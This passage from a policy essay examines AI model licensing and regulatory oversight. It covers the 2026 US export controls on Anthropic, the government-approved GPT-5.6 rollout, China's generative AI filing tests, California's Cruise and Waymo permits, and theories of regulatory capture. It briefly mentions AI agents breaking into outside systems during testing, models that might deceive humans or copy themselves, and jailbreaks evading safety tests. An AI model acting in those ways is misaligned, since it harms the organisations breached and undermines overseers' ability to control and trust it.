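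For future models, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to those that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for government testing. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic "fail[ed] to adhere to its commitments", according to the June 30 letter quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm notes that the specific terms are undisclosed. Anthropic is therefore in much the same position as a company with a conditional licence, but other developers can't look up what they would have to promise.

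### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI went through a similar review without a legal order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

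On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. The government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had known it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected officials to approve individual customers. It objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that this would keep the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It complied because it thought this was the surest route to a broad release within weeks.

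CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public launch followed two days later. OpenAI's chief executive told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

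A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This may well be legally true, since OpenAI could have refused the White House's request. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every later developer. His evidence is circumstantial, because OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the June 12 letter. Still, OpenAI probably had a good reason to accept a restriction it openly disliked when it had a model ready to sell.

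### A framework nobody can read

OpenAI and the White House both treated the summer's arrangements as temporary. The executive order had given agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and OpenAI expected it to lead to a repeatable process for later releases. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

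Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework ruled out such help, developers would lose one of the few outside examiners with the expertise to disagree with an American agency. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

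### How it compares with a licence

A licensing body can refuse permission before an activity begins. The Commerce Department could refuse Anthropic permission to serve foreigners, but it began requiring that permission three days after launch and claimed no power over use by Americans. The White House acted before the public launch of GPT-5.6, but had no evident legal power to stop it. Neither case is licensing in the full sense, but the result for the companies was much the same, because each waited until officials were satisfied before offering its model to everyone.

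Critics from different political camps call the arrangement licensing without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order creates "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June 12 decision "the worst version" of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold for danger. Rozenshtein finds the use of export controls at least legally plausible on its face, but he too wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

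The government has published no criteria for approving a model. It could publish what counts as a failure and still keep the test questions secret. It has a reasonable argument for keeping the questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. The House members asked what Anthropic would have to do to have the restrictions lifted, and who would decide. A company can't prepare an application without knowing both.

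Lutnick gave Anthropic a legal basis and named a general risk, but did not describe the danger specifically. At first, Anthropic received evidence of the jailbreak only verbally. Officials denied having made any decision about GPT-5.6, so they had none to explain. The next developer can't learn from either case which safeguards would have been enough.

**Appeal.** Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the Act's safeguards for licence holders and its provisions on court review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable and Mythos controls on June 23, and the department withdrew them a week later. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge in court.

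Four days before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos but met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The government reportedly had no plans then for export controls on other models with similar hacking ability. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about more than one company, but they gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties and OpenAI a request.

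The administration also had a dispute with Anthropic unrelated to Fable 5. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as vindicating the Pentagon's break with the company. By September, Lutnick's view of Anthropic had changed. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant only that the company had improved its safeguards, but a developer could reasonably conclude from the remark that good relations with the administration would help its next release.

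None of this proves that officials acted out of favouritism. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His stronger point is that secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. In his hypothetical examples, a president quietly gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or holds back a company's release while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. If the government published its criteria and reasons, a rejected company could compare its treatment with that of its rivals, even if no official had behaved badly.

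Under the executive order, developers offer access before release, but the order does not provide for inspections afterwards. Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks and let the government test its fixes, so officials will learn something about Fable 5 in use, but they will depend heavily on what the company finds and tells them. The threat to restore the export controls is powerful, but officials could act on it only if they discovered a breach.

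A review of public releases can also miss dangers that arise earlier. In 2026, AI agents built by leading developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems during testing and internal use. Officials who examine whether customers could misuse a finished product may not examine whether the developer can contain its own agents while building and testing it. The executive order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered, but it ties the 30 days of government access to a planned release, so that access doesn't extend to models kept for internal use.

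A later agreement focuses more on the companies' internal practices. On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore its auditor's warnings without breaking the law. On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The appointment does not give Clayton the power to refuse a licence. He would need a statute for that, such as one with the Frontier Act's emergency orders, or another improvised use of an existing law.

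## What do permits already issued to AI operators show?

The US release approvals of 2026 are too recent and too secret to show much about how companies behave once they have permission. There is more evidence from China, which has required public generative AI services to register since 2023, and from California, which has issued permits for self-driving cars for about a decade. Their records can help show whether the authorities approved weak operators, who noticed when something went wrong, and how fast officials then withdrew permission.

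### China's registration works like a licence

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public. They leave out research and development, so a company can train and test a model privately without registering. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials apply this rule to nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

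China's earlier rule for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), which draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers, describes a much stricter procedure for generative AI. A company usually starts with an ordinary algorithm registration, which is mostly a formality. It then submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts to try the model before launch. If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, dislikes the model's answers, the company has to adjust the model and try again.

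Angela Zhang has described this procedure as a filing requirement that replaced a licence, while Matt Sheehan thinks officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits better, because the regulator can keep a service from launching.

Companies test their own models by following guidance from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) lists 31 risks, including subversion, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. A developer builds three banks of questions and tests its model on samples from each.

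| Question bank | Recommended minimum | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model can therefore pass the general test with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. The third bank prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question, because the bank must include questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

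Most of the required questions concern content the government wants to control. TC260 recommends at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under "socialist core values" and discrimination, or 850 in total. The other 14 risks need only 20 each, or 280. The 2024 document also told providers to watch for models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these. A draft national standard published three months later dropped that passage, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise). A company could therefore register a model under these requirements without anyone checking whether it could help make biological weapons.

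The company normally runs the tests itself. It may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody did. The draft standard did not require testers to try to trick the model, so a model could pass by refusing direct questions and still answer disguised ones. One anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden training data and hide it from the regulator.

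Officials run their own tests, which makes the process harder to cheat. Provincial offices often want better results than the guidance specifies, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. NetEase recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a Wall Street Journal report of question databases with 20,000 to 70,000 entries, and describes safety reports of more than 100 pages. But making a test of political content longer does not provide evidence about biological weapons.

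The final national standard took effect in November 2025 and gives more detail than the draft on topics such as personal data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, comes with a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What happens after registration in China?

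By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use models already on the list. These figures count services, so they don't show how many companies or separate models the agency has approved.

The list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Beijing's city government has started coaching applicants individually and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).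 Faster approvals could mean that officials have become less demanding, or that companies have learned what to submit. The totals are not enough to determine which, because the CAC does not publish failed applications.

Even a refusal would be hard to identify. Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can keep changing its model and reapplying. A wrongly refused company would therefore look like one whose application was taking a long time. In May 2024, the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of them registered. But research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

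The register also shows little about how a service changes after approval. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filings and found that they generally cover whole families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry, although only R1 is a reasoning model. TC260 tells companies to reassess a model themselves after an important update, but Bit Wise found little guidance on which updates count as important. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to the filing details of only one registered service.

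Officials do act against services already online. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, including failure to register, weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material. Authorities removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. They found violations through routine monitoring, technical screening, public complaints and the platforms' own checks. They dealt with more than 2,400 further websites and apps in the second phase, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Operators that refused to correct problems faced warnings, fines, removal or closure.

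These numbers suggest busy enforcement, but neither report gives the number of offenders that had registered. If nearly all of them had skipped registration, the campaign is little evidence of whether the CAC approves weak operators. If many had registered, it would suggest that the CAC had approved bad services or stopped watching them. The running total doesn't help, because the CAC added 133 new services to the 1,112 listed at the end of August and subtracted none, giving 1,245. Either no service lost its registration in those two months or the total leaves out removals.

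In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Penalties that year mostly concerned content and failures to file. Users and officials can see an indecent reply, but poor security may stay hidden until somebody steals the model.

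### California's two permits for one car

California's record is easier to judge because outsiders can see crashes and the state has to explain its decisions. A driverless taxi there needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

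To get a deployment permit, a company had to submit its own test data, certify that its cars could obey traffic laws, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The DMV reviewed the documents but did not test how the software drove, so officials depended heavily on what the company chose to tell them. Chinese officials would depend on companies in the same way if they had no test accounts.

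On August 10, 2023, the utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. General Motors controlled Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, voted for the expansion. He said that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed the technology could make roads safer.

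That is a weak basis for letting both companies expand across a city at once. The commission could have approved a small increase and required the missing data before allowing another. Within eight days of the vote, Cruise agreed to a similar limit after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, it halved its San Francisco fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, while the agency investigated.

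### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV said Cruise had shown a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later reported that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. None of the employees mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than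 100 people at Cruise already knew about it.

The DMV obtained the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise the same day. Until then, Cruise could still carry passengers, 22 days after the crash. The DMV lacked the full video for the first 11 days, so Cruise's silence explains much of that delay, but the DMV took another 11 days to act after obtaining it.

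Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle the utilities commission's case and $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were tiny for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion, and losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. It never resumed driverless rides in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

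Cruise was probably a false approval. The crash alone does not prove it, because a competent human driver might also have hit a woman thrown in front of the car, and few driving tests would have included what happened next. Cruise's treatment of its regulators is stronger evidence. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The commission could have looked for these problems before the vote by comparing Cruise's incident reports with the fire department's records and asking about anything missing.

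### Waymo under the same agencies

Waymo received its expanded permit at the same meeting and is still operating. If the commission had refused both companies in August 2023, as city officials wanted, it would have kept a much stronger operator off the streets. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been. Waymo chose the comparison and has an interest in the result, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

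Of the two companies that got permits through the same procedure, one did well and the other misled its regulators within two months. Two companies are too few to measure how reliable the procedure was. Still, passengers could learn very little from the permits about which company to trust.

Waymo has had failures too. In late 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, used bus cameras to document about 20 times when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Some of these happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. The company issued a recall in December. California's permit agencies had no role in Texas, but a fault in shared software can affect cars in every city where a company operates.

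In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted the federal regulator the same day. That report let investigators start work without first having to find out what had happened, the step that delayed the DMV in Cruise's case.

California still divides the permits between the two agencies, but a state law that took effect in July 2026 gives the DMV another source of information. Police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer has to pass it to the DMV. Before the law, officers had nobody to ticket, so when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only report it to the company. The DMV also proposed rules in 2025 that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation without suspending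 the whole permit. A regulator with that power can act sooner on limited evidence, because a mistaken restriction would harm the company less than a mistaken suspension.

### India's two-week permit requirement

India's government dropped a permission requirement for AI models before using it. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to obtain "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry had recently criticised Google over its Gemini model's answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

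Start-up founders and investors protested that the requirement would slow Indian companies down. Within days, the minister of state responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission. Companies still had to label unreliable models and warn users that the answers might be wrong.

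Industry pressure clearly mattered, but the requirement was also unusually easy to abandon. The advisory set no standard for deciding whether a model was under-tested and no deadline for the government to answer an application, and lawyers doubted that it was binding. China's government also softened its rules between the first draft and the final version in 2023, but it kept the security assessment, which the CAC could enforce through an algorithm registry it already had.

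## Why would a licensing body approve too readily or watch too little?

A licensing body can drift into weaker approval and oversight without announcing any change, whereas India's ministry dropped its permission requirement publicly. Officials may come to worry more about refusing good applicants, or conclude after some years without problems that there is little left to find.

### The approval cut-off

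Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that an applicant is unsound. If she approves, she risks a false approval, which costs A, so her expected loss is p × A. If she refuses, she risks a false refusal, which costs R, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × R. Approving is the better choice when the first loss is smaller than the second, which means when

p < R / (A + R).

In an invented example, a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal, so A = 9 and R = 1. The cut-off is 1/10, and she approves anyone with less than a 10% chance of being unsound. Then the government tells her that the country is losing investment, and she raises R to 3. The cut-off rises to 3/12, or 25%. She now approves an applicant with a 20% chance of being unsound, whom she would have refused before on the same file.

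She would also reach 25% if she left R at 1 and cut A from 9 to 3, perhaps because she expected to be in another job before any accident happened. An outsider who sees only the approvals can't tell whether R or A changed.

A higher cut-off can be justified. Imagine 100 applicants, each with a 20% chance of being unsound. Approving them all lets in about 20 unsound ones, and at 9 units of harm each, the total is 180. Refusing them all turns away about 80 sound ones, for a total of 80 if each false refusal does the public 1 unit of harm, but 240 if it does 3. A growth mandate therefore improves decisions if officials had been ignoring real losses, such as patients going without a useful drug. It makes decisions worse if the losses are the same as before and only the political pressure has grown. Fear of blame lowers the cut-off. If A feels like 99 to an official, she will refuse anyone with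 more than a 1% chance of being unsound.

Her estimate of p can also be wrong, since the applicant usually supplies most of the evidence. If a developer leaves out its worst test results, she might put p at 8% when the full evidence would have led her to 30%. She would then approve the application even under the strict cut-off.

### When breaking a condition pays

After approval, a licence works only if the holder keeps to its conditions. A firm that cares only about money will comply when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from a breach.

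Suppose a large developer must complete a safety evaluation before release. Skipping it would let the developer release 90 days early and earn an extra $500 million. The fine is $1 million a day, the minimum in the Risk Evaluation Act. Ninety days of fines come to $90 million, which could ruin a start-up, but this developer would be $410 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine falls to $45 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the breach.

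Real companies also worry about lawsuits, lost customers and employees who resign or talk to the press, and some managers obey the law because they think they should. But where those pressures are weak, the licensing body needs a heavier threat, most obviously revoking the license.

Suppose the licence is worth $20 billion to the developer. If officials have a 50% chance of detecting a breach and always revoke the licence when they do, the developer's expected loss is $10 billion, twenty times the $500 million it would gain from the breach. The breach pays only if the developer thinks officials would revoke the licence in fewer than about 5% of the cases they detect.

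That can be a reasonable belief if the government depends on the developer. If ministries, hospitals and the army all use its model, revoking the licence disrupts them immediately, while skipping an evaluation may never cause harm. Even officials who meant the threat would then have good reasons not to carry it out, and the developer can predict this. If it puts the chance of revocation after detection at 1%, its expected loss from revocation falls to $100 million. Even with the $45 million in expected fines added, the breach is still well worth committing.

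California could suspend Cruise without stranding San Francisco's passengers, because Waymo was still running. The US restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 show that a government will sometimes cut off a leading AI developer. But customers had other models to use, and officials lifted the last controls after 18 days. A government that had built its own systems around a single model would find it much harder to cut off that model's developer. It could more believably threaten to stop the developer from taking new customers or releasing its next model, since neither would interrupt the services the government already uses.

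Less frequent inspection can also stop a large penalty from deterring a breach. If a breach would gain the developer $500 million and the penalty is $2 billion, the developer complies as long as the chance of detection is above 25%. If budget cuts lower that chance from 40% to 30%, the developer still complies, and the licensing body may decide that the cuts were harmless. A further fall to 20% makes the breach profitable, even under the same law and penalty.

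### Ten quiet years

Years without an accident should make a regulator less worried. The difficulty is to know by how much.

Suppose a regulator starts by expecting one serious failure every ten years from a licence holder. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 9) is equivalent to having watched the firm for ten years and seen a serious failure in one of them. Her estimated chance of a serious failure in the coming year is 1/(1 + 9), or one in ten. Each year without a serious failure adds one to the second number. After ten such years her belief is Beta(1, 19), and her estimate has fallen to 1/(1 + 19), or one in twenty.

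This reasoning is sound only if she would have noticed any serious failure. If she would have noticed only half of them, the same ten years should lower her estimate from 10% to about 6.8%. If she would have noticed none, her estimate should not change. Even with perfect detection, ten years is a short time, because a firm with a true failure rate of 10% a year has about a 35% chance of getting through a decade without a serious failure.

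A regulator who cuts inspections sees fewer faults and may take this as proof that the firm needs fewer inspections. This can lead to further cuts even when everyone acts in good faith. The risk is smaller where failures are obvious, such as plane crashes, which people notice with or without an inspector. But the theft of a model's weights might go unnoticed for years, so a clean security record is weak evidence of good security unless somebody has been looking hard for breaches.

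The calculation is also reliable only if the coming year resembles the past ones. A frontier developer may replace its model several times in a decade, so ten good years with weaker models are poor evidence about a much more capable one.

### Who gains from a licence?

None of this explains why officials would give R too much weight, or why they would stop looking. Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations, some of which predict that licensing bodies will be too strict.

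The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He thought that an industry often wants protection from new competitors more than any other help from the state. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, but a licensing requirement can keep them out. Voters rarely resist because each loses too little to study the issue, while the industry can offer a political party money and votes.

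Most of his examples are, or at least look like, false refusals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The federal body that insured bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry by 60%. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

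Stigler's theory therefore predicts that a licensing body will turn away sound newcomers. Lax inspection of existing licensees is a further inference, but a plausible one, since an industry that can influence who gets a licence would probably also use that influence to make the licence conditions easier to meet.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his confident tone suggests. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both it and the research behind it. According to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021), industries have opposed new regulation too often for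 Stigler to be right about where most of it comes from, and capture theory is more useful for explaining what happens once a regulator exists.

In the 1976 version by Sam Peltzman, another economist, officials arbitrate among competing interests and don't always side with business, as Laffont and Tirole describe it. His later work, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepts that safety rules can do good on balance and still protect large firms, which can more easily bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective. The 2010 banking reforms similarly led many smaller banks to leave the market. If Peltzman is right, a licensing body can be expected to become stricter when the victims of an accident organise and more lenient when producers regain influence.

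### What the examiner keeps back

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a narrower problem, in which an agency does not report what it finds. The model has a firm, an agency that examines it, and a Congress that relies on the agency for information. The firm's costs are either high or low, and the agency obtains proof of which they are with a probability that depends on the agency's budget. It can hide this proof but can't forge it. Congress overpays a low-cost firm when it doesn't know that the firm's costs are low, so such a firm will reward the agency for claiming to have found nothing.

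The reward is rarely a bribe. It may be the hope of a later job, a friendship, an absence of public criticism, or help from a politician whose campaign the firm supports. These are inefficient ways to pay somebody. If the firm has to spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1, and the truth would cost it $100 million, it can offer them the equivalent of at most $50 million. Congress can prevent the deal by paying them at least that much extra for reporting the proof. (The dollar figures are made up, but the condition is the model's.)

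No government pays inspectors bonuses on that scale. In the model, Congress can instead reduce what the firm stands to lose from an honest report. It gives a firm that claims high costs a weaker incentive to cut them, so a low-cost firm gains less by passing as a high-cost one. The weaker incentive also reduces efficiency somewhat.

The model deals with a monopoly's costs, so applying it to safety licences is an extrapolation. But the examiner of a frontier developer could be in a similar position. A single finding might delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and she may hope to work for the developer. If she reports that the tests were inconclusive, her superiors can't easily tell whether she hid something or lacked the time and equipment to find it. A licensing body could lower the stakes by letting a bad result restrict part of a release instead of stopping all of it.

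Concealment can also serve people who want the firm to produce less. In one version of the model, production causes pollution, and local residents benefit when Congress is badly informed about a high-cost firm, because Congress then orders less output. The residents and the firm want different facts hidden, but their pressures add up. The residents' influence even raises the firm's profits if Congress can't shut the firm down. The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), states the broader result that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. In a licensing dispute, a developer's opponents might likewise want an examiner to hide a favourable test result, which would lead to a false refusal.

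### A regulator with a name to protect

An agency may be too slow to approve even if nobody has captured it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that cares about its reputation for protecting consumers. The main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gained wider powers in 1962 after declining to approve thalidomide. If such an agency approves a dangerous product, a later recall won't restore its reputation, so it treats approval as irreversible. It therefore has a reason to wait even when an applicant passes the simple cut-off.

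With the earlier values of A = 9 and R = 1, approving an applicant that has an 8% chance of being unsound carries an expected loss of 0.72, and refusing it carries one of 0.92. If another month of testing would show for certain whether the applicant is sound, and delaying a sound applicant by a month caused a tenth of the loss of refusing it, the expected loss from waiting would be only about 0.09. Real tests are seldom so conclusive, but in Carpenter's model the value of further evidence still makes the agency demand more than the cut-off requires. Its demands fall towards the cut-off as evidence accumulates. Some products never get approval, although the agency never formally refuses them.

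Delay can also damage an agency's reputation. When the FDA was reviewing an AIDS drug called ddI, protesters swamped its headquarters, and it approved the drug quickly. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter said the agency's decisions have generally become faster over the past 50 years. He credited computers, more staff and rule changes, and noted that the FDA sometimes demands less evidence when a disease is severe and has no treatment. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't always make an agency stricter. Much depends on whether the people waiting for a product are better organised than the people it might hurt.

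Carpenter's regulator also unintentionally favours familiar firms. When a company has applied many times, the agency is less uncertain about its next product and approves it sooner. Within limits, the agency may even approve a product from a familiar company with a worse than average safety record before an identical product from an unknown company. Large firms benefit most because they apply more often. A body that licensed frontier models would repeatedly see the same few developers, so a newcomer with a sound first model could expect the longest wait.

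This undermines Stigler's recommended method of inferring a regulation's real purpose from who gains by it. Large firms gain under both a captured agency and Carpenter's neutral one. To tell the two apart, Carpenter suggests comparing large and small firms that have made the same number of earlier applications. Capture becomes more likely if the large firms still get faster decisions, but if their advantage disappears, familiarity explains it.

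His model covers only approval, because the agency in it can't recall products. The same concern for reputation could make an agency reluctant to inspect what it has approved, since every serious fault it finds leads people to ask why it missed the fault the first time. Such an agency might review products strictly before approval but make little effort to find faults afterwards. If so, outsiders should find more of the serious faults in approved products than the agency does. An agency that regularly exposed its own mistakes would be evidence against this idea.

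| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth mandate | More approvals for applicants of every kind | Approvals rise only for a few firms, or rose before the mandate |
| Quiet years | Fewer inspections of firms with clean records | Inspections fall just as fast at firms with recent failures |
| Stigler | Refusal of sound newcomers | Newcomers get licences as easily as established firms of equal quality |
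| Peltzman | Strictness that follows organised pressure | No change after an accident or a campaign shifts the pressure |
| Laffont and Tirole | Examiners hide findings when a firm has much to lose | Examiners who hope for industry jobs report as many faults as those who don't |
| Carpenter | Delay, with faster approval for familiar firms | A firm's safety reputation and past applications make no difference |

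Several of these explanations can be true of the same agency. In Carpenter's model, for instance, a firm's political influence increases the advantage it already gets from being first to offer a treatment. Telling the explanations apart usually requires records of failed or abandoned applications, which many authorities, including China's internet regulator, don't publish.

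## Do deadlines and growth targets lead to weaker approvals?

For decades, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about refusals. In 1992, Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews and the FDA works to a deadline. The agency had six months to decide on a "priority" drug, usually one that improved significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months to decide on any other. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff.

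### Medicines approved just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal.

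Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with data covering more years. They first checked whether the deadlines had changed when drugs were approved, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Priority drugs showed no such peak before 1992. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month while that was the deadline, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it.

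They then tracked what happened to 337 drugs after approval, allowing for differences in the disease treated, the company's experience, the number of existing treatments, priority status and the year of application.

| Later event | Odds for deadline approvals, relative to others | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
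| Company discontinues a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are very wide because withdrawals are rare. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the central estimate for deadline approvals would be about 12%, with an interval from about 3% to 40%.

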